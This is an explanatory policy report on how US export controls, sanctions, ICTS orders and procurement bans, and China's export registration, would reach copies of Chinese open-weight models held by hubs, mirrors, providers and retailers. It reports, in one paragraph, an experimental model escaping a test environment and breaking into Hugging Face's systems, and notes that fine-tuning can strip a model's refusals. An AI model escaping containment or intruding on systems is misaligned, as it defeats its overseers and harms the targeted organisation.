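# How export controls on foreign open models would spread through model hosting platforms worldwide

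## How open models are hosted, copied and restricted

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI make many of the most popular ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main US model hub, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A model hub is a website that stores and distributes model files. Most people who use an open-weight model get it without dealing with its maker, either from a hub, from someone who downloaded it there, or in a product whose seller got it from another party.

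Through 2026, officials in Washington have talked about restricting the Chinese models. Nobody has yet restricted a widely copied open model across that whole chain of suppliers, so the effects can only be forecast. They depend a good deal on who holds the files and what each holder can switch off.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is a long list of numbers, plus a short program that runs the user's text through them. Training sets the numbers, which are called weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Meta's older Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion. Its weights take up 131 GB in 30 files, according to an engineering post by Hugging Face (2024).

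Anyone who has an open model's files and enough hardware can run it without an account, a key or a connection to the developer, so the developer has no access to revoke. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models. Anthropic had no way to check nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer in the world. It could do this because the weights were on servers it controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts the episode and notes that developers lose this kind of control once they publish weights.

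Developers also lose control of a model's safeguards once they release it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get around a released model's built-in refusals by training it a little further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that doing this to the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer's licence, the legal terms on which it offers the files, still applies, but it only restrains people who expect someone to enforce it. The committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

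Deletion also achieves less than one might expect because the copies are as good as the original, and anyone with the original file's hash can check this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) describes how a program that downloads a file from Hugging Face can recalculate the hash and compare it with the expected one. The same check works on a file from a stranger's server, so a downloader who has the original hash, a single line of text, does not have to trust whoever supplies the copy.

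### The hosting chain

A hypothetical model, Meiyu, illustrates how open models spread. It has 70 billion parameters, about as many as Llama 3 70B. A lab in Beijing trains it and uploads it to a US hub. A computing centre in Singapore mirrors it, keeping a copy of the hub's files on its own server. A hobbyist in Germany compresses it. A US inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them, adds it to its service. A US retailer fine-tunes it, training it further on the retailer's past customer conversations so that it can answer questions about returns.

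The Beijing lab controls little beyond its account on the hub. It can delete Meiyu's page, change the licence for later versions, or choose not to release Meiyu 2. It may well have uploaded the same files to ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China, on the same day.

Three French entrepreneurs living in New York started the model hub Hugging Face in 2016 (Fortune, 2026). NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, says the platform has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Xet*, the file history on a model's page contains small "pointer files", while the weights themselves are kept in remote storage.

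In November 2024 that storage was an Amazon "bucket" in the region us-east-1, in northern Virginia. Amazon's content delivery network, a system of servers that keep temporary copies close to users, then delivered the files from more than 400 locations. Hugging Face was planning ten servers of its own to direct the traffic, four in Virginia, four in Paris and two in Singapore, with the data staying in Virginia. The company may have changed this design since. Under it, a Hugging Face server would direct someone downloading Meiyu in Jakarta to a nearby Amazon cache of the files in the Amazon bucket. Both companies are American, so a US order could apply to the server, the cache or the bucket.

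The hub can remove a model's page, stop downloads, or make users accept conditions before downloading. It does so at its own discretion, and not very predictably. In October 2026 it removed an altered model whose uploader had marketed it for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions, some by the same uploader. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, asked why and got no answer.

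Finding exact duplicates should be easier than that episode suggests. Hugging Face cuts files into chunks, groups new chunks into 64 MB blocks, and stores each block once under its hash, so a second upload of the same Meiyu files would largely point to blocks the hub already has. Altered copies are harder to find, because changing the numbers in a file changes the hashes.

Hugging Face's ownership may also matter, because NVIDIA plans to buy it. NVIDIA says that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder", which would include Chinese developers, but this commercial pledge could not override a legal order. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). On 4 December the companies still aimed to close the deal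 in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

Whether Meiyu remained available in Singapore after a takedown would depend on the type of mirror. Some mirrors only relay requests to the hub and store the files temporarily, so their copies expire soon after the hub stops serving them. Others hold a full copy, which stays until the mirror's operator deletes it or a court in the operator's country orders its removal. People also share weights over BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces to one another, so no single operator could be ordered to remove them.

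Companies also hold a great many copies, which are less visible. The hub's software keeps downloaded files on the user's own disk, and larger firms put an internal registry between the hub and their staff, so that hundreds of developers can use one approved copy. Only the firm can delete the copies in its registry. JFrog, which sells such registries, has built support for Hugging Face's storage format into its product.

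The German hobbyist stores each of Meiyu's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model somewhat less accurate but shrinks the files to about a quarter of their size, a little over 30 GB, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped home computer. The hobbyist uploads the result to the same US hub under a personal account. The hobbyist and the hub can both delete that page, but the Beijing lab can only complain. People then run the small version with desktop tools such as Ollama or LM Studio, both from US companies. A toolmaker can drop Meiyu from its catalogue, but it can't easily stop an installed copy of the tool from opening a file already on the disk.

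After the hub, the inference provider is the most exposed to export controls. It is easy to find because it advertises Meiyu by name, and it can instantly turn the model off for every customer. Those customers have no copy of the weights, so they would need another source the same day.

Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on servers the user owns or rents, which lets the user control whether it keeps running. Companies do it to keep their data in-house and to cut costs, according to a Tom's Hardware article. Its headline suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright US ban nearly impossible. That is about right for individuals who have saved a copy, but large companies with legal departments would probably obey a ban. A cloud firm that rents out the servers could close an account, but it would first have to know which model was running there.

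In mid-2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* treats the incident as a lesson about who controls a rented model.

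The hub's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the team had run a derivative version redistributed by Nvidia, not the Chinese release itself. Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026) relays his remarks from Chinese state radio, which clearly favoured the message. His account still fairly illustrates the chain: a Chinese lab made the model, a US chipmaker altered and republished it, and a US hub ran it on its own machines. Whether a ban on Chinese models would have covered that copy depends entirely on how the ban was drafted.

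Open models also end up in finished products. The US retailer downloads Meiyu and trains an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original weights. It then runs the two on rented servers as a shop assistant, and shoppers can't see that the model came from Beijing. If the retailer merges the adapter into the weights, it creates a new set of files that no longer matches Meiyu's hashes. A supplier could sell the same product to ten other shops.

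TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) warns businesses that they may find fine-tuned Chinese models inside other software, and advises them to record the source, version and hashes of whatever they run. The House Homeland Security Committee, which examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, found much of the use of Chinese models in the US economy hard to track. It adds that replacing an embedded model can take months. The retailer can switch off its assistant in a minute, but putting a replacement in place takes longer.

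### Three meanings of "export controls on foreign models"

The phrase covers measures by three different governments, and they reach different copies of Meiyu.

China can limit what its own labs release, which is an export control in the ordinary sense. Beijing proposed one in October 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a state-affiliated account, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but transfers of the underlying technology abroad would be controlled. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) does not cover technology already made public through open-source release. Such a rule would not affect existing copies of Meiyu, but it might keep Meiyu 2's weights from leaving China.

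The United States can limit what the hub distributes because it hosts the hub. For example, Lawfare lists an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models among the options reportedly under consideration. The United States could also prohibit sending particular models to particular countries, though this would conflict with the site's practice of letting anyone download anything. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the models' openness.

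A host-country order would remove Meiyu from the hub. If the order covered derivatives, it would also remove the hobbyist's version, because the file is stored in Virginia even though the hobbyist lives in Germany. The full copy in Singapore would remain. Of the possible measures, this one reaches furthest abroad, since it cuts off people in Jakarta and Berlin even though no US rule restricts which models they may use.

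Any government can also limit what people in its own territory import or use. It might forbid its agencies to buy products that contain Chinese models, or require models to pass safety tests before they enter the market. Just Security recommends such tests for all models, including Chinese ones. In Meiyu's case, a US measure like these would affect the inference provider and the retailer, but it would not have to stop the hub from serving Germans. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, a version that a US startup has improved, or a derivative that later appears on a European host. These cases are close to the retailer's and the hobbyist's situations, and the term "Chinese model" is not precise enough to settle whether a ban would cover them.

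Writers often don't distinguish export controls from import bans. Tech Policy Press, for example, describes US officials as hinting at "export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open AI models", but a US rule about what Americans may download from China is closer to an import ban. The distinction matters only for working out which copies would disappear.

### Four effects to test

Over-compliance means that a company refuses or removes more than the law requires, to avoid legal risk. If a US order names only the Beijing lab, a hub that deletes the lab's own pages is complying, but a hub that also deletes every other Chinese lab's models is over-complying. Whether removing the hobbyist's compressed copy is over-compliance depends on whether the order covers derivatives, and if the order is vague, careful lawyers will disagree about that.

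Fragmentation means that a shared pool of models splits into separate pools, so the models a developer can find depend on where the developer is. Hosting is quite concentrated to begin with. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes Hugging Face's hub as the primary global platform for open weights since 2019. Tech Policy Press warns that sweeping and ambiguous controls could fracture this kind of ecosystem as other countries pursue their own paths. That warning is a prediction, and it concerned US limits on American technology. Fragmentation could be measured by how much the catalogues of different hubs diverge over time.

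Displacement means that files, developers or users move elsewhere instead of stopping. The same article uses the term "jurisdictional arbitrage" for moving to whichever country has the easier rules. The Beijing lab might upload only to ModelScope, and German users might follow it there. The retailer might replace Meiyu with an American model, a form of displacement that supporters of a ban would welcome. Although displacement and fragmentation are often mentioned together, a great deal of displacement can occur with hardly any fragmentation, for example if everyone left Hugging Face for a single hub in Singapore.

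Loss of research access means that people who study models can no longer get the weights, either because the law forbids it or because their university will not take the risk. It deserves separate treatment because another model cannot replace the one being studied. A retailer can do without Meiyu if some other model answers questions about returns equally well, but a researcher cannot find out whether Meiyu has a hidden backdoor by studying a different model.

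### Where policy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the US has no broad ban on Chinese open models in force. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom nobody may supply US-controlled items without a licence. The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of a ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined an industry letter against broad restrictions. By mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, had found procurement bans and technical defences but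 no new listing of a Chinese open-model developer over the alleged copying of American models. The measures introduced in November concerned chips. New rules restrict remote access to advanced US processors, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* covers a listing over the diversion of AI chips. China has required exporters of the AI technologies on its draft list to register since 16 October. Zhipu, which develops open models, is already on the Entity List, yet Stokel-Walker found altered versions of its GLM-5.3 model on Hugging Face in November.

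## What US law would require of a model host

Zhipu can be on both the Entity List and Hugging Face because US export rules mainly restrict what people may send to a listed company, and they exclude most material that is already public. An official who wanted Meiyu removed from Hugging Face would need some other legal power, and the possible powers apply to different holders of the files.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains which agencies administer US sanctions and export controls. The Treasury administers economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The State Department licenses weapons exports. A model host would mostly have to worry about Commerce and the Treasury.

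### Published files and the export rules

The export regulations apply to nearly everything located in the United States, wherever it was made. If Meiyu's files are on a server in Virginia, sending them to Jakarta would normally be an export, even though a Beijing lab trained the model. But an exclusion for published material takes the files back out of the rules. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the rules no longer apply to software or technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough to meet that test.

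Meiyu fits this fairly comfortably, though a cautious lawyer might have some doubts. Some Chinese licences require large users to sign separate agreements. These limit use more than dissemination, but a licence that stopped a big cloud company from passing the files on might take them outside the exclusion. The same could be true if a hub makes people apply for access and turns some of them down. Weights also don't fit neatly into the regulations' categories, because the definition of software covers programs, and weights are not a program.

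The Biden administration dealt with that last problem in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export controls specifically on model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, if a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing, nobody could export its weights to countries such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies headquartered in the US or a close ally could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models.

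The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and stopped enforcing it. More than a year later, the rule was still formally in effect, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The only export rule written for model weights therefore does not cover open models and is not enforced. Cremean finds that the older controls on AI software are narrow and also apply only to closed models.

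Commerce wrote the exclusion for published material and can narrow it. It has done so for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. It could add a similar paragraph about model weights.

An export rule would do roughly the opposite of what people who want to ban Chinese models are after, because it applies when a file leaves the country or reaches a foreign national inside it. If Commerce removed weights from the exclusion and required licences for them, the hub might have to refuse the user in Jakarta, while an American citizen in Ohio could go on downloading Meiyu as before.

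### What an Entity List entry would do

If a Chinese AI lab were listed, the licence requirement would cover supplies to the lab, whether it was the buyer, a recipient along the way or the final user. When an American downloads Meiyu, the Beijing lab is the supplier and receives nothing covered by the rules. Axios therefore misstated the law when it reported that listing Chinese AI labs "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", a claim it has repeated in later articles.

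A listing would still complicate the hub's dealings with the lab. Suppose the lab uploads Meiyu to a private page a week before release, and one of its engineers in Beijing downloads the files to check them. The hub might need a licence, because unpublished files would be going from Virginia to a listed company. An inference provider might also need one to send the lab unpublished code that helps Meiyu run well on launch day. Both companies could avoid the problem by waiting until the files are public and not sharing their unpublished engineering work with the lab. Meiyu would then launch with less support, and possibly a few days later.

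Unlike an American who downloads the weights, one who uses the lab's own chat service sends prompts to the lab. If a prompt contained a company's unpublished technical drawings, sending it could be an unlicensed export.

Listings can also spread through ownership. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS suspended the rule within two months because of trade talks with China and moved its effective date to 10 November 2026. The rule extends listings only from owners to their subsidiaries, so Commerce's listing of an Alibaba unit would not cover Alibaba itself. A host that removed Alibaba's Qwen models because of that listing would be doing more than the law requires.

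The claim in Axios may still turn out right as a prediction. The original source was close to the administration and may have been describing how companies would react. Their reaction would depend on hosts' incentives, and it can't be determined from the legal text.

### Blocking sanctions

Sanctions go further. If the Treasury blocked the Beijing lab, Americans could not deal in its property or provide it with services, whether or not money changed hands. The hub would have to close the lab's account. An inference provider would have to end any contract with the lab, including any revenue-sharing agreement.

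It is much less clear what would happen to the files. IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions, does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, commercial or not. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The statute's examples include films, compact disks and artworks. They don't include software, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

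A hub's lawyer could argue that weights are pure information, a long table of numbers that anyone may copy. The Treasury could answer that people use Meiyu to do work, and that Congress was thinking of things people read, watch or listen to. The Treasury has also long read the exemption narrowly, as covering finished works but not allowing Americans to commission new ones from a sanctioned party or help to market them. On that reading, the hub might keep a finished Meiyu online but could not feature it on the front page as a favour to the lab.

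Copyright makes the problem worse because the Treasury counts copyrights as property. If the lab holds a copyright in the weights, everyone who uses Meiyu under the lab's licence arguably has a continuing dealing with a blocked party, including the US retailer and the Americans who download from the German hobbyist. The law is unsettled on whether anyone can own a copyright in weights, since a machine produced the numbers. No court has decided how these rules apply together to an AI model, and few hosts would want to be the first to litigate the question.

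### Orders against technology from foreign adversaries

The measure that best fits a model hub is the Commerce Department's power over transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which newspapers mention less often. President Trump used IEEPA to give Commerce this power in 2019. Commerce can prohibit a transaction, or attach conditions to it, if the technology comes from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and poses an unacceptable risk to national security. China is on the list of adversaries.

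The ICTS regulations define a transaction broadly, to include acquiring, importing, transferring, installing and using technology. The definition's examples include hosting applications for consumers to download. A single order naming Meiyu could therefore bind the hub, the inference provider and the retailer. It could even bind an American with a copy on a laptop, though that would be harder to enforce.

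Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of products, as it did in January 2025 for Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. It used the same powers against a single company when it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024.

These powers come from IEEPA, so its exemption for information limits them too. In 2020 federal judges blocked Commerce's first attempt to ban TikTok partly on that ground, because the app carried users' videos. The government would have a stronger argument against Meiyu, which does not carry messages between people, but it would have to make that argument in court.

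### Private letters to one company

BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter needs no public consultation and applies as soon as the company receives it. The June directive that led Anthropic to switch off two closed models had much the same form. Its legal basis was that access to a hosted model counts as an export, which Khawam notes is open to question.

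A letter about Meiyu would have an even weaker basis, because BIS would also have to get around the exclusion for published files. The hub could challenge the letter, but would have to decide whether to obey it in the meantime. A letter binds only the company that receives it. Other hosts might hear about it without seeing its terms, and would then have to guess what BIS objected to.

### Procurement bans

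The bans on Chinese models that Congress has passed concern the government's own purchases. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the investment firm High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20 percent of. Contractors may not use any of this AI when performing a Pentagon contract. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as scientific research or security testing.

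The section does much less about other Chinese developers. It only requires the secretary to consider issuing guidance against products from "covered" companies, a broad group that includes any AI company based in China. If the secretary issues guidance against a product, contractors must stop using it for Pentagon work. The section by itself does not ban Meiyu anywhere unless Meiyu's lab has ties to High Flyer. A companion provision in the act, AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems*, covers national security systems run by intelligence agencies or their contractors.

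Legal summaries can make the statute seem stricter than it is. The law firm Freshfields tells contractors that the provisions mainly target the DeepSeek family, but also that the definition of covered AI requires them to look into a model's origins and ownership. A compliance officer who reads this may decide that it is simpler to forbid every Chinese model, which the statute doesn't require.

The phrase "developed by" also leaves unclear whether the ban covers models that other companies derive from DeepSeek's. The ban covers the models DeepSeek released after further training Meta's Llama, because DeepSeek developed them, although the base model is American. A US startup that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model can argue that it, not DeepSeek, developed the result. The section covers "successor" models but does not mention derivatives.

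None of this prevents a hub from offering DeepSeek's files to the public. The contractor ban applies only to work on the contract, so an inference provider could serve DeepSeek to commercial customers if it kept the model off the service it sells to the Pentagon. Congress's 2018 restrictions on Huawei equipment are harsher, because they stop agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment even in unrelated business. A similar rule for AI would make an inference provider choose between Meiyu and its government customers.

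### Meiyu under each measure

The table applies these measures to the invented model. "Arguable" means that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Measure | Lab's page on the US hub | German hobbyist's copy on the hub | US inference provider | US retailer's assistant | Full copy in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for the lab | May stay, but the hub may not send the lab unpublished technology without a licence | May stay | May keep serving Meiyu | May keep running | Unaffected |
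| Blocking sanctions on the lab | Account must close; keeping the files up is arguable | Arguable | Must end any deal with the lab; serving Meiyu is arguable | Arguable | No direct effect |
| ICTS order against Meiyu | Must go | Must go if the order covers derivatives | Must stop | Must stop if the order covers use and derivatives | Unaffected |
| BIS letter to the hub | Depends on the letter; open to challenge | Depends on the letter; open to challenge | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
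| Section 1532, if the secretary issues guidance on Meiyu | May stay | May stay | Must keep Meiyu out of Pentagon work | Must keep it out of any Pentagon work | Unaffected |
| Licence requirement for published weights | Americans may download; foreigners may need a licence | Same as the lab's page | Arguable for foreign customers | May keep running in the US | New downloads from the hub may need a licence |

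Only the ICTS order clearly requires the hub to delete anything. Sanctions produce the most doubt, and they also frighten companies the most.

### Why a host might remove more than it must

A host that is unsure of the law has to weigh a small chance of a large penalty against whatever the model brings in. Let *p* be the probability that keeping the model online turns out to be a violation that the government punishes, *F* the penalty, and *V* the value of the model to the host over the same period. If the host cares only about expected cost, removal pays when

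*p* × *F* > *V*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *V* / *F*.

In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the export regulations was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The figure under IEEPA was $377,700. The government adjusts both for inflation. A company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not intend to break the law, while a wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

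Suppose, using invented values to illustrate the method, that Meiyu's page is worth $20,000 a year to the hub through paying customers who came for it and stayed. If the government would count one violation, the hub should remove the page once it puts *p* above 5.3 percent. But each download might count as a separate violation. With 100 violations, the maximum penalty is about $37 million. The break-even probability then falls to 0.05 percent, or roughly 1 in 1,900, and hardly any lawyer will promise a client that a legal risk is smaller than that.

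The hub has less reason to keep the hobbyist's compressed copy. If the copy is worth $50 a year to the hub, a 1 in 7,500 chance of a single violation is enough to justify deleting it. A hub that can't tell whether an order covers derivatives will lose almost nothing by deleting every small page with "Meiyu" in the name.

An inference provider has more reason than a hub to keep offering Meiyu. Suppose one customer pays it $2 million a year for access, and $400,000 of that is profit. If the government treated the contract as one transaction, the maximum penalty would be $4 million, and the provider would break even at a 10 percent chance of paying it. The provider is the easier target for enforcement, but it also earns enough from Meiyu to pay for a proper legal opinion, which the hub may not. If an opinion costs $30,000 and the page is worth $20,000, the hub saves money by deleting the page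 without finding out whether the law requires it.

Maximum penalties usually overstate the risk, since agencies often settle for less, but recent cases are not very reassuring. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. According to Miller & Chevalier, its compliance staff had applied a legal test that isn't in the export regulations, and BIS imposed the statutory maximum. In June Bosch paid about $36 million over sensors and software that it made in Germany and supplied to Huawei. BIS partly blamed a compliance team too small to keep up with a new rule. Both companies had supplied products to a customer on the Entity List, which is very different from letting the public download a free file. Still, a lawyer at a model hub would notice that misreading a complicated rule was no defence.

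BIS's enforcement budget also rose by $44 million in fiscal 2026, and the agency has requested another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

The simple formula leaves out reasons both to remove models and to keep them. NVIDIA needs BIS licences to sell its advanced chips to China, so if it buys Hugging Face, the hub's owner will have much more at stake with the agency than a fine. But Chinese models are worth more to a hub collectively than page by page, because dropping them all would give users a good reason to try another site. The calculation therefore predicts that a hub would remove many of a named lab's models and their derivatives, but would be much less willing to remove every Chinese developer. Zhipu's addition to the Entity List has not led to even the first kind of removal, which suggests that Hugging Face's lawyers put *p* close to zero for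 an ordinary listing.

### What officials and Congress have proposed

The administration considered four measures on Chinese AI models in 2025, according to Axios. Commerce weighed adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory about the risks of the labs' models. Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain rules against Chinese open models, presumably under its ICTS powers. The fourth measure was an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to keep regulation light blocked all four, though some of those officials have since left.

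The liability order would have changed the host's calculation more than any of the others, because damages from a breach have no fixed ceiling. A host also could not honestly guarantee security. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports a similar warning from Senator Tom Cotton, who wrote to the commerce secretary that audits give only "limited assurances" against hidden backdoors. If the committee and Cotton are right, an order to guarantee security would in effect be a ban.

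The interagency panel approved the DeepSeek listing (in 2025, according to Stan), but the listing has since stalled. Miller & Chevalier counted 143 additions to the Entity List in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

After Kimi K3 came out, officials accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, which here meant training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for industrial-scale copying of this kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. A designation for copying would punish a lab for its conduct, whether or not its models were dangerous to use.

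The White House has meanwhile left open models out of its main AI policy. Its framework for testing new models before release is voluntary and expressly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In November officials were discussing a much milder idea. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would apply to the retailer in the Meiyu example but not to the hub. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

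The harshest of the bills in Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. If downloading counts as importing, the ban would cover every American who downloaded Meiyu from a Chinese site. Hawley introduced the bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in Washington, and it has not become law.

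Later proposals are mostly narrower. The No Adversarial AI Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in June 2025 (MeriTalk), would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies with ties to China and other adversaries. Representative Bill Huizenga's draft, described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models, then consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them. Another bill, covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the House committees grouped their recommendations under five headings, including "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", none of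 which calls for a ban.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 could matter more for derivatives. The Armed Services Committee reported U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) to the full chamber on 15 June 2026, and its section 1651 has a clause on "derivative models", the category missing from the 2026 act. How much such a clause covers will depend on how it defines a derivative. A fine-tuned copy of Meiyu keeps most of Meiyu's structure and starts from its weights. A model distilled from Meiyu's answers may share none of those weights, in which case comparing files would not reveal the connection. Hosts would have to rely largely on uploaders to disclose a model's ancestry, which uploaders would then have a reason to withhold.

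The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. If that happens to the House's China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The First Amendment objection

A host that challenged a takedown order would probably argue that the government was suppressing speech, and precedent gives that argument some support. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, and a law professor named Peter Junger sued because he wanted to post some on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The host could also cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) to address the files' foreign origin. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post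 office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans have a right to receive what foreigners publish, even though the Beijing lab has no First Amendment rights in China.

The government would likely reply that weights are not like source code. People write and read source code, but nobody wrote Meiyu's 70 billion numbers and nobody can learn much by reading them. Almost every user cares about what the file does. Courts have accepted this kind of reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

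If a court took that approach, the government would have to show that the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not burden much more speech than necessary. National security would easily meet the first requirement. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied this kind of test to the law forcing TikTok's sale and unanimously upheld the law. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on exports, and Cremean expects courts to uphold the agencies' decisions.

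The second requirement is harder for the government to meet, and much depends on what the order covers. An order that made the hub close one lab's account over copied technology would probably survive. An order against all Chinese models and their derivatives would take down work by American researchers and companies who had modified the models and wanted to publish the results. They have speech rights of their own, and weights are a large part of what they publish. They could also argue that the order burdens Americans without keeping Meiyu from anyone determined to get it, because the same files remain available in Singapore.

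The reasons officials give for a ban could weaken their case in court. Some critics object that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions on subjects such as Taiwan. If the government gave that as a reason for a ban, a court might find that the ban targeted ideas and apply a much stricter test, which the government usually fails.

Even a strong constitutional claim would not by itself keep Meiyu online, because somebody has to bring the case. The hub would have to pay lawyers to defend a page that earns it very little. A university or a group of users could sue instead, but if the hub had removed Meiyu voluntarily, they would have no government order to challenge.

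## China's export registration and the supply of new models

Any action a US agency could order a hub to take would come after the Beijing lab had uploaded Meiyu. The Chinese government can act earlier, while the only copies are on the lab's own servers. It took a first step on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48.

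The announcement proposes a list of technologies that exporters could not send abroad, or could send only with a licence. These restrictions were a draft, open for public comment until 15 November. The announcement also requires companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies, from the day of the announcement. The word "implements" in the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) is accurate only for the registration requirement.

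### The catalogue and the TikTok precedent

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which covers an earlier revision of the catalogue, nobody may export technologies on the prohibited list, and exporting those on the restricted list requires a licence. Companies can export all other technologies freely but must register the contract.

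Beijing first used the catalogue to intervene in a dispute over AI software in August 2020. President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, and buyers wanted the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. On 28 August the two ministries added 23 items to the restricted list, including technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. ByteDance said it would comply. Within three weeks it had a tentative deal with Oracle that let it keep the algorithm. Adding the item to the list had changed the negotiations without Beijing needing to refuse a licence.

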